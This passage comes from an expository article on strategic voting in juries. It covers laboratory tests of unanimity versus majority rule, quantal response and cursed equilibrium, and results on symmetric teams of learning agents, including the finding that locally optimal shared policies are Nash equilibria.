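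In 1998, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had predicted that jurors in such juries would often vote to convict against their own signal under a unanimity rule, and that a jury could therefore convict more innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. The calculation from the earlier three-juror example gives the following symmetric equilibria, where a majority of six means at least four votes.

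| Jury and rule | Votes to convict after an "innocent" signal | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted | Verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, majority | 0% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| Three, unanimity | 31.4% | 14.1% | 49.9% | 68.0% |
| Six, majority | 0% | 7.0% | 25.6% | 83.7% |
| Six, unanimity | 65.1% | 18.6% | 48.5% | 66.4% |

Under unanimity, between 30% and 50% of participants with an "innocent" signal voted to convict. This share was close to the prediction for juries of three and below the prediction for juries of six. Under majority rule, people mostly followed their signals, as predicted. The verdicts matched the predictions less well, because the laboratory juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

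Fairly small departures from equilibrium by individuals can reverse the prediction that a jury of six convicts more innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Suppose that under unanimity half of the jurors with an "innocent" signal vote to convict, and 10% of those with a "guilty" signal vote to acquit. The jury then convicts 5.7% of innocent defendants instead of the predicted 18.6%, because a single vote to acquit is enough for an acquittal. Under majority rule, if 10% of jurors with each signal vote against it, the share rises from 7.0% to 10.7%.

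The two kinds of departure have very different effects on welfare. If jurors with an "innocent" signal convict 50% of the time instead of 65.1%, and nobody else errs, the verdict is right 65.1% of the time instead of 66.4%. The loss is small because accuracy changes slowly near its maximum. Adding the stray votes to acquit lowers accuracy to 58.4%.

Guarnaschelli and colleagues used quantal response equilibrium, a model that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had developed, to explain both the votes and the verdicts. In this model, players choose better actions more often, but not always, and they expect the same of one another. In the usual form of the model, a player takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda v}$, where $v$ is the action's expected payoff. Players choose at random if $\lambda = 0$ and approach exact best replies as $\lambda$ grows. The researchers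 estimated $\lambda$ from the data, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the model than a successful prediction would be.

The experiment tests whether people find the best symmetric profile, not the theorem that this profile is an equilibrium, which is proved. People come close to the profile as individuals but not always as groups. The experiment does not show how they reason because, as Esponda and Vespa observe, almost any vote is a best reply to some belief about the other jurors. Some people may also vote to convict under unanimity merely because they do not want to be the one who decides the outcome.

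Later experiments mostly agree with the individual results. Nageeb Ali and colleagues (2008) confirmed them and found few differences between juries that voted simultaneously and juries that voted in turn. Marco Battaglini and colleagues studied elections in which some voters had no information. These voters often abstained, leaving the choice to informed voters, as they should in a team, where an uninformed vote can only cancel an informed one. When some votes always went to one side, uninformed voters tended to offset them. Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, found that in several variations of the jury game, many participants voted as if they understood when their vote mattered. Most failed to do so in another variation, perhaps because they had to draw information from counterintuitive strategies.

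### Cursed equilibrium

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed an equilibrium concept in 2005 for players who neglect what others' actions reveal. In a cursed equilibrium, players correctly predict how often the others take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. Let $s_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid t_{-i})$ be the probability that the others take the actions $a_{-i}$ when their types are $t_{-i}$, and let $\bar{s}_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid t_i)$ be the average of this probability over the types that player $i$ thinks possible. A player of type $t_i$ chooses the action $b$ that maximizes

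$$\sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} \mid t_i) \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[(1-\chi)\, s_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid t_{-i}) + \chi\, \bar{s}_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid t_i)\Big]\, u_i(b, a_{-i};\, t).$$

In a cursed equilibrium, the number $\chi$ measures how much players neglect the connection between the other players' actions and their types. If $\chi$ is 0, the equilibrium is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. If it is 1, players act as if the others' actions had nothing to do with their types. The name comes from the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction overpays because they ignored that the other bidders had seen reasons to bid less.

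Fully cursed jurors infer nothing from supposing that everyone else is voting to convict, so they vote according to their own signal. In a jury of three under unanimity, jurors with an "innocent" signal vote to convict 31% of the time if $\chi = 0$, 19% if $\chi = 1/4$, and never if $\chi \geq 1/2$.

Esponda and Vespa note that Eyster and Rabin used the model to explain the errors in the experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues. For a jury of six, a $\chi$ of about 0.38 moves the predicted rate of voting against one's signal in the right direction, from 65% to 50%. But the same value lowers the prediction for a jury of three to 11%, and participants voted against their signals at least 30% of the time. Cursedness therefore cannot explain the results for both group sizes without some other source of error, such as the random mistakes in quantal response equilibrium.

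In another experiment, Gary Charness and Dan Levin gave buyers a choice like the one with the uncertain firm, with values of 20 and 119. A cursed buyer believes that an accepted offer of 20 would buy a firm of average value. This makes the low offer look better than it is, so a cursed buyer, like a rational one, offers 20. About half of the participants still offered too much, which neglect of the seller's information does not explain.

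A cursed equilibrium is a strategy profile, so its welfare cannot exceed that of the best profile. Apart from this bound, a theorem about the best or worst Bayes–Nash equilibrium does not apply to it, because a cursed player may be able to gain by switching strategies.

### Symmetric teams of learning algorithms

Developers who train several AI agents for a common goal often give them all the same policy, a rule for choosing actions, and adjust it in small steps that raise the common payoff. This procedure can stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although a very different one might be better.

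Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, proved that when agents with a common payoff follow a locally optimal symmetric policy, no agent can gain by deviating alone, however large the deviation. The proof uses McLennan's argument that if one agent could gain by deviating alone, all the interchangeable agents could gain by each making that deviation with a small probability. Because this probability can be as small as we like, there would be a better symmetric profile arbitrarily close to the original, which contradicts local optimality. Only some of the agents need to be interchangeable. The result still holds approximately if the agents' payoffs differ slightly or training stops near an optimum.

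The theorem applies to games with private information through Harsanyi's strategic form, in which each action is a whole plan. Emmons and colleagues point out that this form is symmetric even for very different agents, as long as each is equally likely to end up in any given position. For example, two taxis may start in different parts of a town, but their programs are interchangeable if the programmer must write them before knowing which taxi will start where.

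Once a shared policy has reached a local optimum, retraining one agent while the others stay fixed cannot improve the team's performance. At least two agents have to change together to improve it.

Joint changes can improve on a symmetric equilibrium and so make it unstable. The two volunteers who must turn up for different tasks succeed half of the time if each tosses a fair coin. If one goes to the kitchen with probability $1/2 + \delta$ and the other with probability $1/2 - \delta$, they succeed with probability $1/2 + 2\delta^2$, which is 52% for $\delta = 0.1$. The coin toss is therefore unstable, because two small changes together improve on it. The symmetric equilibrium of the jury of three is unstable in the same way. If one juror convicts after an "innocent" signal 30 percentage points more often than in that equilibrium, and another 30 points less often, the verdict is right 68.8%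 of the time instead of 68.0%.

Emmons and colleagues proved that in a broad class of team games, a locally optimal symmetric profile is stable under small joint deviations exactly when nobody randomizes. They exclude degenerate games, such as those in which the exact mixture of actions makes no difference. A stable symmetric profile need not be the best profile overall. Suppose a team of ten robots scores 1 if all choose $a$, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses $b$ and the rest choose $c$, and nothing otherwise. If each robot chose $b$ with probability 1/10 and $c$ otherwise, they would succeed only 39% of the time, so the best shared policy is for all to choose $a$. Small joint deviations do not improve on this policy, although the team would score slightly more if one robot chose $b$ and the rest chose $c$.

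To see how often instability arises, Emmons and colleagues generated 100 team games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. They ran two algorithms ten times each on every game. One was a standard optimization method, and the other was the replicator dynamic, a model of evolution in which strategies that earn more than average spread. When payoffs were random, the best symmetric solution involved randomizing, and was therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the game's size. In games that rewarded everyone most for choosing the same action, the best solution was always stable.

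The same runs indicate how often learning reaches the best symmetric equilibrium. A single run found the best known solution up to 93% of the time in small random games, but as little as 24% in harder cases. The best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time. Runs that ended elsewhere could still have reached an equilibrium, like the one in which the doctors all recommend the same treatment whatever they have found.

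Computing the true optimum is NP-hard, so the benchmark was the best of the twenty runs, and the success rates may be somewhat too high. The games were small and had no private types, and the algorithms knew the payoffs exactly. The simulations show how often a random game has an unstable solution, but not how much a team loses when such a solution breaks down. The theorem also assumes that an agent can shift a little probability to any single action. A policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution, as a policy for steering a vehicle might, cannot do this.

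In 2025 Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues proved that computing an equilibrium that respects a team's symmetries is as hard as the general problem of finding a point where gradient descent, the standard method of step-by-step improvement, stops. No known method solves this problem quickly in every case, so even an equilibrium that guarantees nothing about welfare can take a long time to find.
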